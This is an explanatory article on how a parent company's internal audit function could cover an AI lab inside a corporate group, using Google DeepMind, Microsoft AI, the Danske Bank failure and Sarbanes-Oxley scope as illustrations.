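# Group internal audit and AI labs inside large technology companies

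## Internal audit, corporate groups and the AI labs inside them

Internal audit is the function inside a company that independently checks its governance, risk management and controls and reports its findings to the board of directors. It dates back to the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies. In a corporate group, where one company controls many others, the parent's internal audit function can cover the whole group and is then called group internal audit.

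Some of the leading AI developers are part of large corporate groups. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, and Microsoft has its own AI organization. The parent company's internal auditors, whose methods took shape largely around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a 2002 US law on company accounts), can therefore audit work whose worst risks are not financial. The extent to which they do so is much less clear.

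### What internal audit is, and what it is not

People use the term "internal audit" in two ways. Loosely, it means any audit that insiders carry out. In corporate governance, it means a team that is independent of senior management and evaluates whether the company's risk management works, as Schuett (2024) describes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. A chief audit executive leads the team, which reports directly to the board, typically to the audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts and the auditors. A parent company's internal audit function is of this second kind.

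The team produces assurance, which is an evidence-based statement on whether an activity's controls work, made by someone who does not run the activity. A manager's sincere belief that the controls work does not count. A control is any step meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as a rule that two people must approve a release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define assurance in much the same way in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, using a definition from the profession's own standards.

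The outside auditors' job, by contrast, is to examine the company's financial statements and give shareholders an opinion on them. Ernst & Young audits both Alphabet and the group's British AI company, DeepMind Technologies Limited. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 shows how narrow such an opinion is. In the front part, the directors state that the company's policies and processes "effectively identify, evaluate, manage and mitigate" its risks. Ernst & Young checked that this part agreed with the accounts and met the legal requirements, and that the audit had revealed no material misstatements in it. It gave no further assurance about the directors' statements. The audit fee was £47,000, for a company with revenue of £1,325 million. That audit cannot be expected to discover whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and Ernst & Young does not claim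 otherwise.

A lab's tests of its own models are not internal audit either, even when insiders run them well. Developers test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, at various points during training. As Schuett points out, the people running the tests are often the people building the model. They have strong incentives to release it quickly, so they may play down a worrying result without noticing. Some developers reduce this bias by having a separate team test the model before release with prompts the builders have never seen. But these tests assess the model, whereas an internal auditor assesses whether the company chose the right tests, whether anyone senior saw the results, and whether a bad result would have stopped anything.

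Hiring outsiders to run the tests does not close this gap by itself. Gomez and colleagues reviewed the assurance that AI developers were getting by late 2025 and found it largely confined to narrow technical matters. It included security certificates and evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which tested particular capabilities and behaviours of particular models. Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone gave assurance about company-wide controls or about whether developers followed their own safety rules.

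### The three lines

Companies commonly divide these roles using the Three Lines Model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the people who run an activity and are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in fields such as security or compliance, who support and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line, and it checks the other two.

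Suppose a lab is about to release a model, and the engineers who trained it report that it gives no useful help with a cyberattack. A separate safety review team challenges that report. The reviewers ask whether the engineers tried hard enough to draw the ability out, and whether the result would hold if a user gave the model better tools. They may run their own tests or ask the lab to delay the release.

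The auditor's job is to determine whether this review works. An auditor might take the last ten releases and look for evidence that each review came before the launch, then read the minutes, interview the reviewers, count their objections and trace what happened to each one. If an executive overrode the reviewers, the auditor would check whether the board was told. If the reviewers never objected in ten releases, the auditor would have to find out whether all ten models were fine or the reviewers had stopped looking. An auditor could do this without being able to build a model, but would need enough skill to recognise a weak test. People with both that skill and an auditor's training are presumably rare.

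Schuett acknowledges criticism of the scheme but notes that most listed companies have adopted it. In practice, it can be hard to tell which line a team belongs to. For example, safety researchers who design the tests, run them and then advise on the release are doing first-line or second-line work, even though having "safety" in the team's name can make them look independent. Somebody else has to check that work, however good it is.

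### Why a board needs its own source of information

A board of directors appoints and removes the top executives and is responsible for overseeing risk, but most of its members serve part-time. Alphabet's directors met eight times in 2025 and its audit committee thirteen times, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). One of the committee's three members is also president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. Part-time directors get most of what they know about an AI lab from the company's executives.

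Schuett treats this as a principal-agent problem, in economics a situation where one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. The board is responsible, but the executives have the information and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. Internal audit gives the board a second source of information. The executive in charge of risk reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust that report, which may, for instance, rest on a flawed method.

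The best-known example of how much it can matter when directors lack information is OpenAI, which has no corporate parent of this kind. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and board members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Schuett treats the case cautiously because many details were not public, and concedes that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed.

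The directors of a corporate group are further removed from an AI lab's work than the directors of a standalone lab. Alphabet's board, for example, oversees a search engine, YouTube, a cloud computing business and driverless cars as well as an AI lab, so information about one model's safety review passes through more layers of management before it reaches a director.

Schuett wrote that, based on public information, the leading AI developers, including Google DeepMind, did not seem to have set up an internal audit function. But a lab inside a corporate group may have a parent with such a function, as Google DeepMind does in Alphabet. Alphabet tells its shareholders that its audit committee reviews the appointment of an internal auditing executive and any significant issues that the internal audit team raises. Whether that team's work extends to the lab depends partly on the lab's legal status.

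### Parents, subsidiaries and divisions

A parent company controls other companies, called subsidiaries, usually by owning their shares. Each subsidiary is a separate legal person with its own directors and debts. A division is a part of a company that management has defined as a unit. It may have thousands of staff and a head called its chief executive, but it is legally the same company as the rest and has no directors of its own.

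This matters because directors owe legal duties to their own company. In Britain, section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (its shareholders). Deloitte's *Section 172(1) Statement*, made by the directors of one of its British companies, explains that directors must also have regard to matters such as the long-term consequences of a decision and the interests of employees. A subsidiary's directors therefore have their own legal reason to ask whether its risks are under control, and an auditor who finds a problem can report it to them. A division has no directors of its own, and its head is an employee who answers to the parent's management. There is a limit to what a subsidiary's directors can be expected to do, though, because where the parent owns every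 share, the members whose benefit they must promote are ultimately the parent.

Google DeepMind is an organisation inside Google, formed in 2023 from teams at DeepMind, a London lab, and Google Brain, a Google research group. Google LLC is itself a wholly owned subsidiary of Alphabet. The older British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, which dates from 2010, still exists alongside the organisation. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)* listed it as an active private limited company in 2025, and CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a somewhat later commercial profile, also lists it as active, with two directors.

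DeepMind's 2024 accounts describe a company that provides research and development services to other companies in the group, which is not the same thing as the lab. Its immediate owner is DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company. Google LLC, an intermediate parent, has promised it financial support, and Alphabet is the ultimate parent. The company's two directors in 2024 were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded the lab and was running it at the time, was not a director. The merger with Google Brain, which remade the lab, had "no impact on the operations of the company".

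Alphabet also publishes DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the directors' account of how they carry out their legal duties, on its own investor website. The directors write that other Alphabet companies employ the workforce. They also write that management gives the Alphabet board relevant information on compliance and some other matters, which is then shared with DeepMind's directors. These directors have legal duties at the British company but seem to be a secondary audience for information about it, when one might have expected their board to pass that information up to Alphabet's.

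The lab's leadership has meanwhile moved closer to Google's. In August 2026, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over daily management and become Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. The announcement doesn't mention a board for him to chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He was still in charge at the end of November, according to Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

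Engineers at Google DeepMind told Nolan (*Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, 2026) that the lab was losing some of its independence and that Google was partly absorbing it. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Whoever is right, management grants that autonomy and can take it back. For audit purposes, the lab looks like a division of Google with a British subsidiary.

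Microsoft's case is simpler. Microsoft AI began in March 2024 as a consumer unit responsible for the Copilot assistant, led by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind cofounder. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI then barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence alone and capped the size of the models it could train. Fortune (2025) reported that these restrictions were changing when Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. In March 2026, another executive, Jacob Andreou, took over Copilot and Suleyman kept the frontier models, according to GeekWire.

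Nadella and Suleyman, in *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, presented all this as "org changes" within Microsoft. Suleyman's title there is executive vice president and CEO of Microsoft AI, and Thurrott's *Microsoft Reorgs Its AI Businesses* adds that he reports directly to Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft 2.5*). Suleyman was still CEO of Microsoft AI in November, when Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, covered his worries about AI that improves AI.

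Neowin calls Microsoft AI a division. That is very probably right, since nothing about the reorganisation suggests a separate company, though a trade publication's wording is weaker evidence than a company register. If Microsoft AI is a division, "CEO" is only a job title, and an auditor of Microsoft AI would have no board to report to below Microsoft's own.

### Three claims about the parent's auditors

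An auditor can check an AI lab inside a corporate group against two kinds of document. A frontier safety framework contains a developer's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks, and for what must be in place before anyone uses or releases them. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a particular model's risks are acceptable for a stated use.

The sentence "Alphabet's internal audit covers Google DeepMind" could mean that the parent's auditors have the authority to audit the lab. The evidence for this is ownership, together with the written mandate that the board gives its auditors. The claim is likely to be true for a unit that the parent fully controls, but it tells an outsider very little.

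It could also mean that the auditors *do* audit the lab, which is a much stronger claim. Auditors don't have time to examine everything, so they list everything in the group that they could audit, called the audit universe, and choose from it by risk to make an audit plan, which the board or its committee approves. An AI unit could stay on the list for years without entering the plan. Support for this claim would be the plan itself, an audit report, or a plain statement from the company that an audit took place.

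The sentence could also mean that the auditors give assurance about the lab's safety, but the fact that they audit the lab does not establish that. Auditors visiting DeepMind Technologies Limited might properly spend their time on its research tax credit, which the directors single out as a source of uncertainty in the accounts, or on the £1,011.9 million that other group companies charged it in 2024 for staff and related costs. Neither has any bearing on whether a model is dangerous. For assurance about safety, somebody independent of the lab has to examine the safety controls, gather enough evidence, and reach a conclusion on whether they work.

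## How a parent's audit function covers a subsidiary

Group internal audit runs in a yearly cycle. The parent's board gives the auditors their authority. The auditors list everything they could examine, rank it by risk and propose a plan. Then they carry out the audits, report their findings and check that managers have fixed any problems. A subsidiary can lose audit coverage at any of these steps, even if the parent's authority over it never changes.

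The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) writes the profession's rules. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) cover the whole audit cycle but contain fairly little about corporate groups, and the more detailed guidance comes from banking. That guidance doesn't bind technology companies, but a bank with a foreign subsidiary has some of the same problems as a technology company with an AI lab.

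There is also a well-documented failure in banking, at Danske Bank, Denmark's largest. In 2007 Danske bought the Finnish Sampo Bank, including a subsidiary in Estonia that it turned into a branch a year later. The Estonian business had thousands of customers who lived outside the country, including many from Russia and other former Soviet republics. In its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle estimated that about €200 billion flowed between 2007 and 2015 through the accounts it investigated, and it expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious. Danske had internal auditors both in Estonia and at group level.

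### From the charter to the risk assessment

The cycle starts with the internal audit charter, in which the board sets out the auditors' authority, role and scope. Under the IIA's rules, the scope may cover the whole organisation, or the board may limit it, for example by geography. A parent can therefore exclude a unit it wholly owns. For banks, the Basel Committee, an international committee of banking supervisors, advises in *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) that every activity and entity should be in scope, including subsidiaries. Similarly, for companies in general, the *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025) from the Chartered IIA, the professional body for Britain and Ireland, calls for unrestricted scope and a public charter.

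ECIIA's *Internal Audit Within a Group* (2018), a position paper from the European confederation of audit institutes, says the subsidiary's audit committee, too, should endorse the parent's charter and methods. If local law requires something different, the subsidiary should submit the deviation to the parent's audit committee or chief audit executive.

Formal authority over a subsidiary doesn't help auditors who can't read its files. Danske Bank's Estonian branch had its own IT platform, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. In 2008 Danske dropped a plan to move its Baltic businesses onto the group's systems because it would cost too much, so the group's customer and transaction monitoring never covered the branch. An AI lab that keeps its test results and model logs in its own systems could be just as opaque to the parent's auditors, even if they have full access, if they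 can't interpret the records.

The auditors next list what they could audit, which is called the audit universe. The IIA suggests, but doesn't require, building one out of business units, processes, programs or systems. How the auditors divide up the group affects what they examine. If the entry is "DeepMind Technologies Limited", they might examine that company's finances and consider it covered. The decision to release a Gemini model probably involves people in several group companies and might not appear under any of them. An entry for the process itself, such as "release of frontier models", would cover it.

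Danske seems to have had a version of this problem. According to Bruun & Hjejle, a separate group of employees looked after the Estonian branch's non-resident customers, but most presentations about the branch contained little or nothing about those customers. A list of the bank's activities based on those presentations would have included the Estonian branch but omitted the non-resident business, which was the part that mattered.

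The chief audit executive must assess the organisation's risks at least once a year, with input from the board and senior management. The IIA suggests that the audit plan may need updating every quarter or even every month where things change fast, which seems about right for an AI lab. It also warns auditors not to rely on management's information about risks unless they have concluded that management handles risk effectively.

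Danske's directors and top executives based their risk assessments on reports from the Estonian compliance and internal audit functions. In a 2017 statement on the causes of the failure, Danske Bank acknowledged that these functions had not been independent enough of the local organisation. The Estonian branch also looked unimportant. The Baltic businesses were a small part of the group, and the non-resident customers posed no significant credit risk, so the bank set aside little capital for them. A ranking by capital at risk would have put the branch near the bottom.

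### What counts as impact

A common way to rank risks is to multiply likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. Suppose a technology group's auditors are considering advertiser billing, supplier payments and AI model releases for their audit plan. They could measure impact by the money the group would lose or by the harm to people outside it.

| Candidate | Likelihood | Financial impact | Score by money | Harm to outsiders | Score by harm |
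|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising billing | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Supplier payments | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| AI model release | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 15 |

The AI unit can rank last or first among the group's risks, with the same model and the same likelihoods, depending on how "impact" is defined. If impact means money lost by the group, supplier payments come first and the AI unit comes last, because a bad release might lead to some refunds and embarrassment, which are minor next to the group's advertising revenue. The AI unit comes first by a wide margin when impact means harm to outsiders, because a model that helps someone carry out an attack could hurt a great many people.

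The chief audit executive could also combine the two measures. If harm to outsiders gets a share *w* of the weight and money gets the rest, the model release scores 6 + 9*w*, supplier payments 12 − 9*w* and advertising billing 10 − 6*w*. The release ties with supplier payments at 9 when *w* is one third, and leads at any higher weight. The auditors could therefore give money more weight than harm to outsiders and still put the AI unit first, though the exact threshold depends on these invented scores. The scale also understates extreme risks, because its top rating is 5. At the same likelihood, a disaster that killed thousands would score only a quarter more than a harm rated 4.

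The IIA's rules allow both readings. The glossary defines impact as the effect of an event, and mentions only effects on the entity's own strategy or business objectives. For a company with mainly commercial objectives, that favours the ranking by money. But the standard on due professional care requires auditors to consider the interests of other stakeholders, and the accompanying guidance covers the public, its need for safety, and risks with no obvious link to the company's strategy. The Chartered IIA adds that financial materiality should not be the only test of which controls are material. An auditor could put the model release first and be well within the rules, but could probably also defend putting it last. An outsider therefore learns little from a company's description of its audit plan as "risk-based" without knowing what the company counts as impact.

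### The audit plan

A high score doesn't guarantee that a unit will be included in the audit plan that goes to the board. The chief audit executive also has to consider which audits the law requires (separate rules determine which financial controls are in scope), which auditors are free, and whether they have the right skills. A team can easily put off auditing a unit that none of its members understand.

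If the audit plan leaves out a high-risk area, the IIA requires the chief audit executive to tell the board why and to explain how limited resources have affected coverage. The plan should also list the audits that would have come next with more resources. A director who wants to know whether the group is neglecting its AI unit could start with that list.

A subsidiary would usually have its own audit plan, which forms part of the group's. Under ECIIA's scheme, the subsidiary's board cannot change an audit that the group has requested unless the group's audit committee agrees, so an AI unit's directors could not cancel one on their own.

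### Fieldwork, the report and the fixes

During fieldwork, the auditors compare what the unit does with what it should do, for example under its own written policy. Any gap between the two is a finding. They have to document the work well enough for another competent person to repeat it and get the same result. Managers can obstruct an audit without refusing it. The IIA's examples include supplying information late, restricting access to people or records, and pressing auditors to change their findings.

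In an AI unit, auditors' lack of skill may be a bigger problem than obstruction. Auditors must not take on work unless they have the competence to do it or can acquire it. The chief audit executive can train staff, borrow an expert from elsewhere in the company as a guest auditor, or use co-sourcing, in which outside specialists do part of the audit while the company's own function stays in charge. However, a guest auditor who understands frontier models will very likely come from the lab and may well return to it. The Basel Committee wants a sufficiently long "cooling-off" period before auditors recruited from inside a bank examine work they used to be responsible for. AI methods change within months, so a long enough break might also leave the expert's knowledge out of date.

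Danske's group auditors found serious failures when they looked closely at the Estonian branch in the first quarter of 2014. The branch didn't know enough about its customers, who owned them or where their money came from. Staff screened customers and payments mostly by hand, and did not respond properly to suspicious ones. An outside consultancy's report confirmed these findings that April. According to KYC360's *Lessons for financial crime professionals*, a whistleblower had reported concerns in December 2013, after years in which senior management had not acted. Auditors could have found the evidence earlier, but the group apparently didn't look properly until the whistleblower complained.

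After the fieldwork, the auditors write a report. It must give the audit's scope and any limits on it, the findings in order of importance, and a conclusion on whether the controls work. It must also list who is responsible for each fix and when they should finish. The chief audit executive decides who receives the report, and must include people who can make sure the findings get proper attention.

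For a group function, "the board" would normally mean the parent's board. The subsidiary's directors might get the full report, a summary or nothing, depending on the charter and local law. ECIIA wants significant issues to go to the "local board/group Audit Committee", which leaves it unclear whether both must be told. At Danske, the auditors wrote in February 2014 that the branch had clearly broken money-laundering rules. According to OCCRP, an organisation of investigative journalists, that letter went to two members of the executive board, the bank's top management. The board of directors may have learned of it some other way, but a chief audit executive should make sure the directors are told.

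Then the auditors must confirm that managers have made the fixes. They ask about progress, keep a record of what is still open, and go back to test the more important fixes. If managers miss a deadline, the auditors must get an explanation, and the chief audit executive judges whether senior management has in effect accepted more risk than the company's limits allow. If senior management doesn't resolve the matter, the chief audit executive must tell the board, but isn't responsible for solving the problem. Danske shut down the non-resident business at the end of 2015, nearly two years after the audit letters, and closed the last accounts in early 2016.

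In a subsidiary, a fix may depend on money or systems that the parent controls. For example, the Estonian managers couldn't have moved to the group's monitoring system on their own. Everyone may also accept a fix that hasn't worked. The Estonian regulator ordered improvements in 2007. When it inspected again in 2009, it found that the branch had followed up properly, according to the Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator. The non-resident business continued for another six years. An auditor who follows up needs to check that a new procedure exists and test whether it catches anything.

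### Central, placed and local auditors

A parent can do all this auditing with one central team. The auditors use the same methods in every unit and don't depend on a unit's managers for pay or promotion. A central team can also employ a few specialists whom no single unit could keep busy. But its members visit each unit only now and then, know less about daily work there, and may not notice when something important changes between visits.

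Another option is to keep the leadership central and place auditors in the units. The Chartered IIA recommends that the head of audit for a subsidiary or division report primarily to the group's chief audit executive, who sets the budget and pay, reviews the audit plan and carries out the appraisal. The local head should also be about as senior as the managers under audit, since a junior auditor would find it hard to challenge the head of a lab. Auditors placed in a unit hear about problems earlier, but they work alongside the people they audit and after some years may come to share their views. Under the institute's code, the chief audit executive should consider each local head's independence and length of service at appraisal.

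The subsidiary can also have its own audit function, which reports both to its own board and to the group's chief audit executive. The Basel Committee accepts this arrangement for banks, and ECIIA recommends it where a local function exists. In ECIIA's version, the group recommends whom the local board should hire or dismiss as head of audit and what to pay them, and steers their yearly appraisal. The local board gets auditors who answer to it and know the local rules. But if the board and the chief audit executive disagree, the head of audit is in an awkward position, and ECIIA's version gives the group more influence over that person's career.

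Danske Bank's Estonian branch had its own internal audit function, but this did not prevent the money-laundering scandal there. The function was not fully integrated into the group's, as KYC360 notes, and it was too close to local management. Having local auditors also report to group audit is of little use if group audit does not check their work.

For an AI unit, the choice depends partly on whether there is a real board to report to. A division has no board, so the group can use either a central team or auditors placed in the division. Google DeepMind's British subsidiary has directors, but a local audit function would be reporting to people with little say over model releases. For a lab like this, placed auditors whose pay and careers are controlled by the group's chief audit executive seem better. They would learn enough about the work to ask good questions, and the lab's managers would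 have less power to punish them for doing so.

### What a subsidiary's directors may rely on

A subsidiary's board doesn't have to set up its own audit function. Under the Basel Committee's guidance, a subsidiary bank's board may use the parent's auditors if their work at the bank is of "sufficient scope" for the board to meet its legal responsibilities. The board is still responsible for seeing that management maintains adequate controls and that the audits are effective, even if it hires an outside firm to do the auditing.

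The subsidiary's directors may treat a group audit as evidence about their own company if it covered that company and they know what the auditors tested, for which period, and what they concluded. They should also be able to question the auditors directly. The existence of a group audit function is not evidence by itself, because the auditors may not have visited the subsidiary for years. A favourable conclusion about the whole group isn't enough either. The IIA points out that a finding can be serious for one activity but not for the organisation, and a report written for the parent's board could reasonably omit such a finding.

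The Basel Committee tells boards not to conclude that internal audit works well just because the supervisor has found no weaknesses.

These expectations apply to banks. No such guidance covers a British technology subsidiary, but its directors have general legal duties, and the same reasoning applies to them. If they state publicly that the company manages its risks effectively, as the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited do, it is fair to ask which audits they have read.

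### Standard 9.5 and the gap between providers

Besides internal audit, a large company usually gets assurance from compliance staff, security teams, outside certifiers and, in AI, external assessors who test models. Standard 9.5 of the IIA's rules requires the chief audit executive to coordinate with these other providers and consider relying on their work. If internal audit relies on that work, the chief audit executive must document the reasons, and internal audit remains responsible for its own conclusions.

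Before relying on another assurance provider's work, the chief audit executive should look at whom the provider reports to, its conflicts of interest, its skills, how it did the work, and whether the evidence supports its findings. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the auditors can retest the work or do their own. The IIA's practice guide *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) describes how to align risk assessments with other providers. One useful tool is an assurance map, a table of the company's main risks that shows who gives assurance on each and how much.

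Professional bodies disagree somewhat about how far internal audit can rely on assurance from other functions. IIA-Australia's *Coordination and Reliance* (2025) suggests that where the first or second line has effective assurance, internal audit may confirm that this assurance works instead of auditing the activity itself. The Chartered IIA is stricter. It says internal audit should never rely exclusively on risk management, compliance or similar functions, and should reduce its own testing only after evaluating how effective the function is in the area being audited. The stricter rule seems right for an AI lab, where the safety team may be helping to build the model it reviews.

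Relying on other reviewers' work saves time, but it can leave a risk unchecked because everyone believes someone else has covered it. Suppose a lab has a powerful unreleased model that staff could misuse inside the company. An external assessor tests how well the model can hack and assumes the lab controls who may use it. The lab's safety team reviews the public release and considers internal access the responsibility of the group's security staff. The security staff have a certificate for the group's access controls, but the certifier never looked at the lab's research systems. Group internal audit sees three providers listed beside "model safety" on its assurance map and audits other areas instead, so nobody has checked who can use the model.

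The example is invented, but the gap is plausible. Gomez and colleagues found that the external assurance developers were getting in 2025 largely did not cover the risks of using frontier models internally before release.

Something similar happened at Danske's Estonian branch. In 2012 the Estonian regulator became worried about the number of non-resident customers and contacted its Danish counterpart, which asked the bank to respond. According to the Danish FSA, the bank's heads of legal and compliance replied that they were well aware of the risks, that the branch's processes took account of them, and that the group's internal audit had assessed those processes. But the group's control functions depended heavily on what local management in Estonia told them, so head office's assurance to the regulators rested largely on the word of the people they were worried about. Bruun & Hjejle found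 that by 2014 the group had recognised that every line of defence had failed, including Group Internal Audit.

An assurance map can expose a gap like this only if its rows are narrower than "model safety". Separate rows for dangerous capabilities, internal access, model theft and the release decision would show that the external assessor covers the first and perhaps none of the others. Each entry should also give the date of the work, the model and systems covered, and what the provider left out. For the most serious risks, internal audit should repeat some of the tests itself.

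## What Sarbanes-Oxley requires and how it shaped parent audit functions

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a US-listed group to assess the group's financial controls every year, whereas the chief audit executive can put off auditing the AI unit for another year. Congress passed the Act in July 2002, after Enron and several other large companies turned out to have published badly misleading accounts.

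For auditors, the Act's central concept is internal control over financial reporting. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, describes this in its *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) as the controls designed to give reasonable assurance that a company's financial statements are reliable and follow US accounting rules. These include a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Other internal controls, such as a rule that two people must approve a model release, have nothing to do with financial reporting.

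### Who certifies and who tests

Section 302 of the Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, which must ensure that material information about the company and its "consolidated subsidiaries", whose accounts it combines with its own, reaches them. Alphabet's chief executive would therefore have trouble disclaiming responsibility for a problem at DeepMind Technologies Limited on the grounds that it is a separate company.

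The two officers must also tell the outside auditors and the audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.

Section 906 adds criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

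Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of the financial year, and to publish the result in the annual report. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to examine and report on that assessment. Smaller companies and some recently listed ones are exempt from 404(b), but not from 404(a).

That exemption may soon cover more companies. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, proposed narrowing the definition of a large filer in *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status*. A company would qualify only if outside investors held at least $2 billion of its shares, up from $700 million, and it had been reporting for at least 60 months, up from 12 (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and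 Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). The SEC estimates that about 60% of the companies now subject to 404(b) would become exempt (cited in Center for Audit Quality, *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*).

An independent AI developer that went public could apparently go five years without an outside auditor's report on its financial controls, however large it was. Alphabet and Microsoft are too big and too long established to qualify for this exemption, so an AI lab inside an established group like these would face stricter checks on its accounts than a newly listed rival.

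### Who requires an internal audit function

None of these three sections mentions internal audit. Management could make its assessment with finance staff or consultants and never set up a function that reports to the board.

The New York Stock Exchange does require every listed company to have an internal audit function. Under rule 303A.07(c), the function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls, as Dunshee explains in *IPOs* (2026). The company may outsource the function, but not to its outside auditor. A newly listed company has one year to comply, and in August 2026 the exchange proposed to allow five. It argued that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects investors and that the exchange's rule now supplements the Act. Anthony Pugliese, the president of the IIA, called five years "far too long", according to CFO Brew's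 *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition*.

Alphabet and Microsoft list their shares on Nasdaq, which has no such rule. In February 2013, Nasdaq proposed one that would have required listed companies to establish and maintain an internal audit function (SEC, 2013). The SEC received 42 comment letters, many from companies' finance chiefs, and Nasdaq withdrew the proposal on May 7 (SEC, *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change*, 2013). Nasdaq told its listed companies that it intended to revise and resubmit it. Thirteen years later, the New York Stock Exchange cited the absence of a Nasdaq rule as a reason to relax its own.

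These rules don't require Alphabet to have internal auditors. Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter* makes the committee responsible for overseeing their objectives, independence and annual plan, but the company could change that charter without breaking any listing rule on internal audit. No exchange or statute sets a minimum amount of work for these auditors, and nothing in the Act stops the board from having them audit the AI lab.

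### From the accounts down to the controls

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the standards for outside auditors of listed companies. One of these standards, *AS 2201*, governs their work under section 404(b) and describes a "top-down approach", in which the auditors start from the published accounts and work down to the controls worth testing. The standard doesn't bind management, but management has good reason to choose controls in a similar way, since the outside auditors will judge the result.

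For example, a hypothetical technology group has pre-tax income of $150 billion and an AI unit that costs $20 billion a year. That cost includes $4 billion in pay, $6 billion in share awards to staff, and the remaining $10 billion in depreciation, the yearly charge for using up the unit's computing equipment.

The auditors begin with materiality, roughly the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. AS 2201 sets no percentage, but a common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax income, which here is $7.5 billion. The auditors can't ignore every smaller error, because several together might exceed that amount.

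Next they identify the significant accounts, where a material error is reasonably possible, in the consolidated accounts that combine the parent and its subsidiaries. They consider each account's size and complexity, how open it is to fraud, and what has changed since last year. The AI unit's $4 billion payroll is below the threshold by itself, but it is part of the group's much larger payroll account. The parent may charge AI development to one of its business segments or hold it centrally as a shared cost, but the choice makes little difference because the money ends up in the same consolidated accounts.

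For each significant account, the auditors then ask what could go wrong. The books might include servers that don't exist or omit some that do. The group might also have overestimated how long its servers last. Suppose the AI unit's servers cost $60 billion and the group spreads this evenly over six years, which gives the $10 billion charge. If the servers actually last four years, the charge should be $15 billion, and the group has overstated its yearly profit by $5 billion. That is below the threshold. But if the group makes the same assumption for all its servers, which cost $150 billion, the charge should be $37.5 billion instead of $25 billion, and the $12.5 billion error is well above the threshold.

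The auditors choose controls to test only after that. One control might be a yearly meeting where engineers and accountants compare the assumed life of the servers with how often the group replaces them. The auditors only have to test enough controls to cover the risk. They may do a "walkthrough", following one server purchase from the order to the ledger and questioning the people who handle it. They check that each control would catch an error if people followed it, and that people do follow it and have the skill and authority to do so.

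So the outside auditors would have plenty to examine in this AI unit, including its payroll, share awards and servers, but no reason to examine its tests for dangerous capabilities. The accounts include the cost of running those tests, as salaries and computer time, but not the results. If someone recorded a failed test as a pass, no balance would change. Under AS 2201, auditors need not test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement.

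Safety test results don't feed into any financial account, however large the AI unit is. If the unit's yearly cost doubled to $40 billion, the auditors might look harder at its servers and share awards, but this would still be true. Saying that a parent's Sarbanes-Oxley work "covers" a large AI unit therefore doesn't show whether anyone checked the safety tests.

### How safety could come into scope

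One exception involves contingent liabilities, which are costs a company may have to bear depending on a future event, such as losing a lawsuit. AS 2201 lists the possibility of large contingent liabilities among the factors that make an account significant. If one of the invented group's models had helped someone cause a disaster, and victims were suing for $20 billion, the auditors would test whether the lawyers had told the finance department about the claims and whether the group had properly estimated and disclosed its possible losses. They would do this after the harm had happened, and they still wouldn't judge whether the group should have released the model.

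A Sarbanes-Oxley audit may not cover the controls against theft of a model. AS 2201 requires auditors to understand the controls against unauthorized use or disposal of the company's assets, but only where the loss could lead to a material misstatement. Companies generally record research spending as an expense when they incur it, so a model that cost billions to develop may barely appear among the assets in the accounts, and a thief could copy it without making any balance incorrect.

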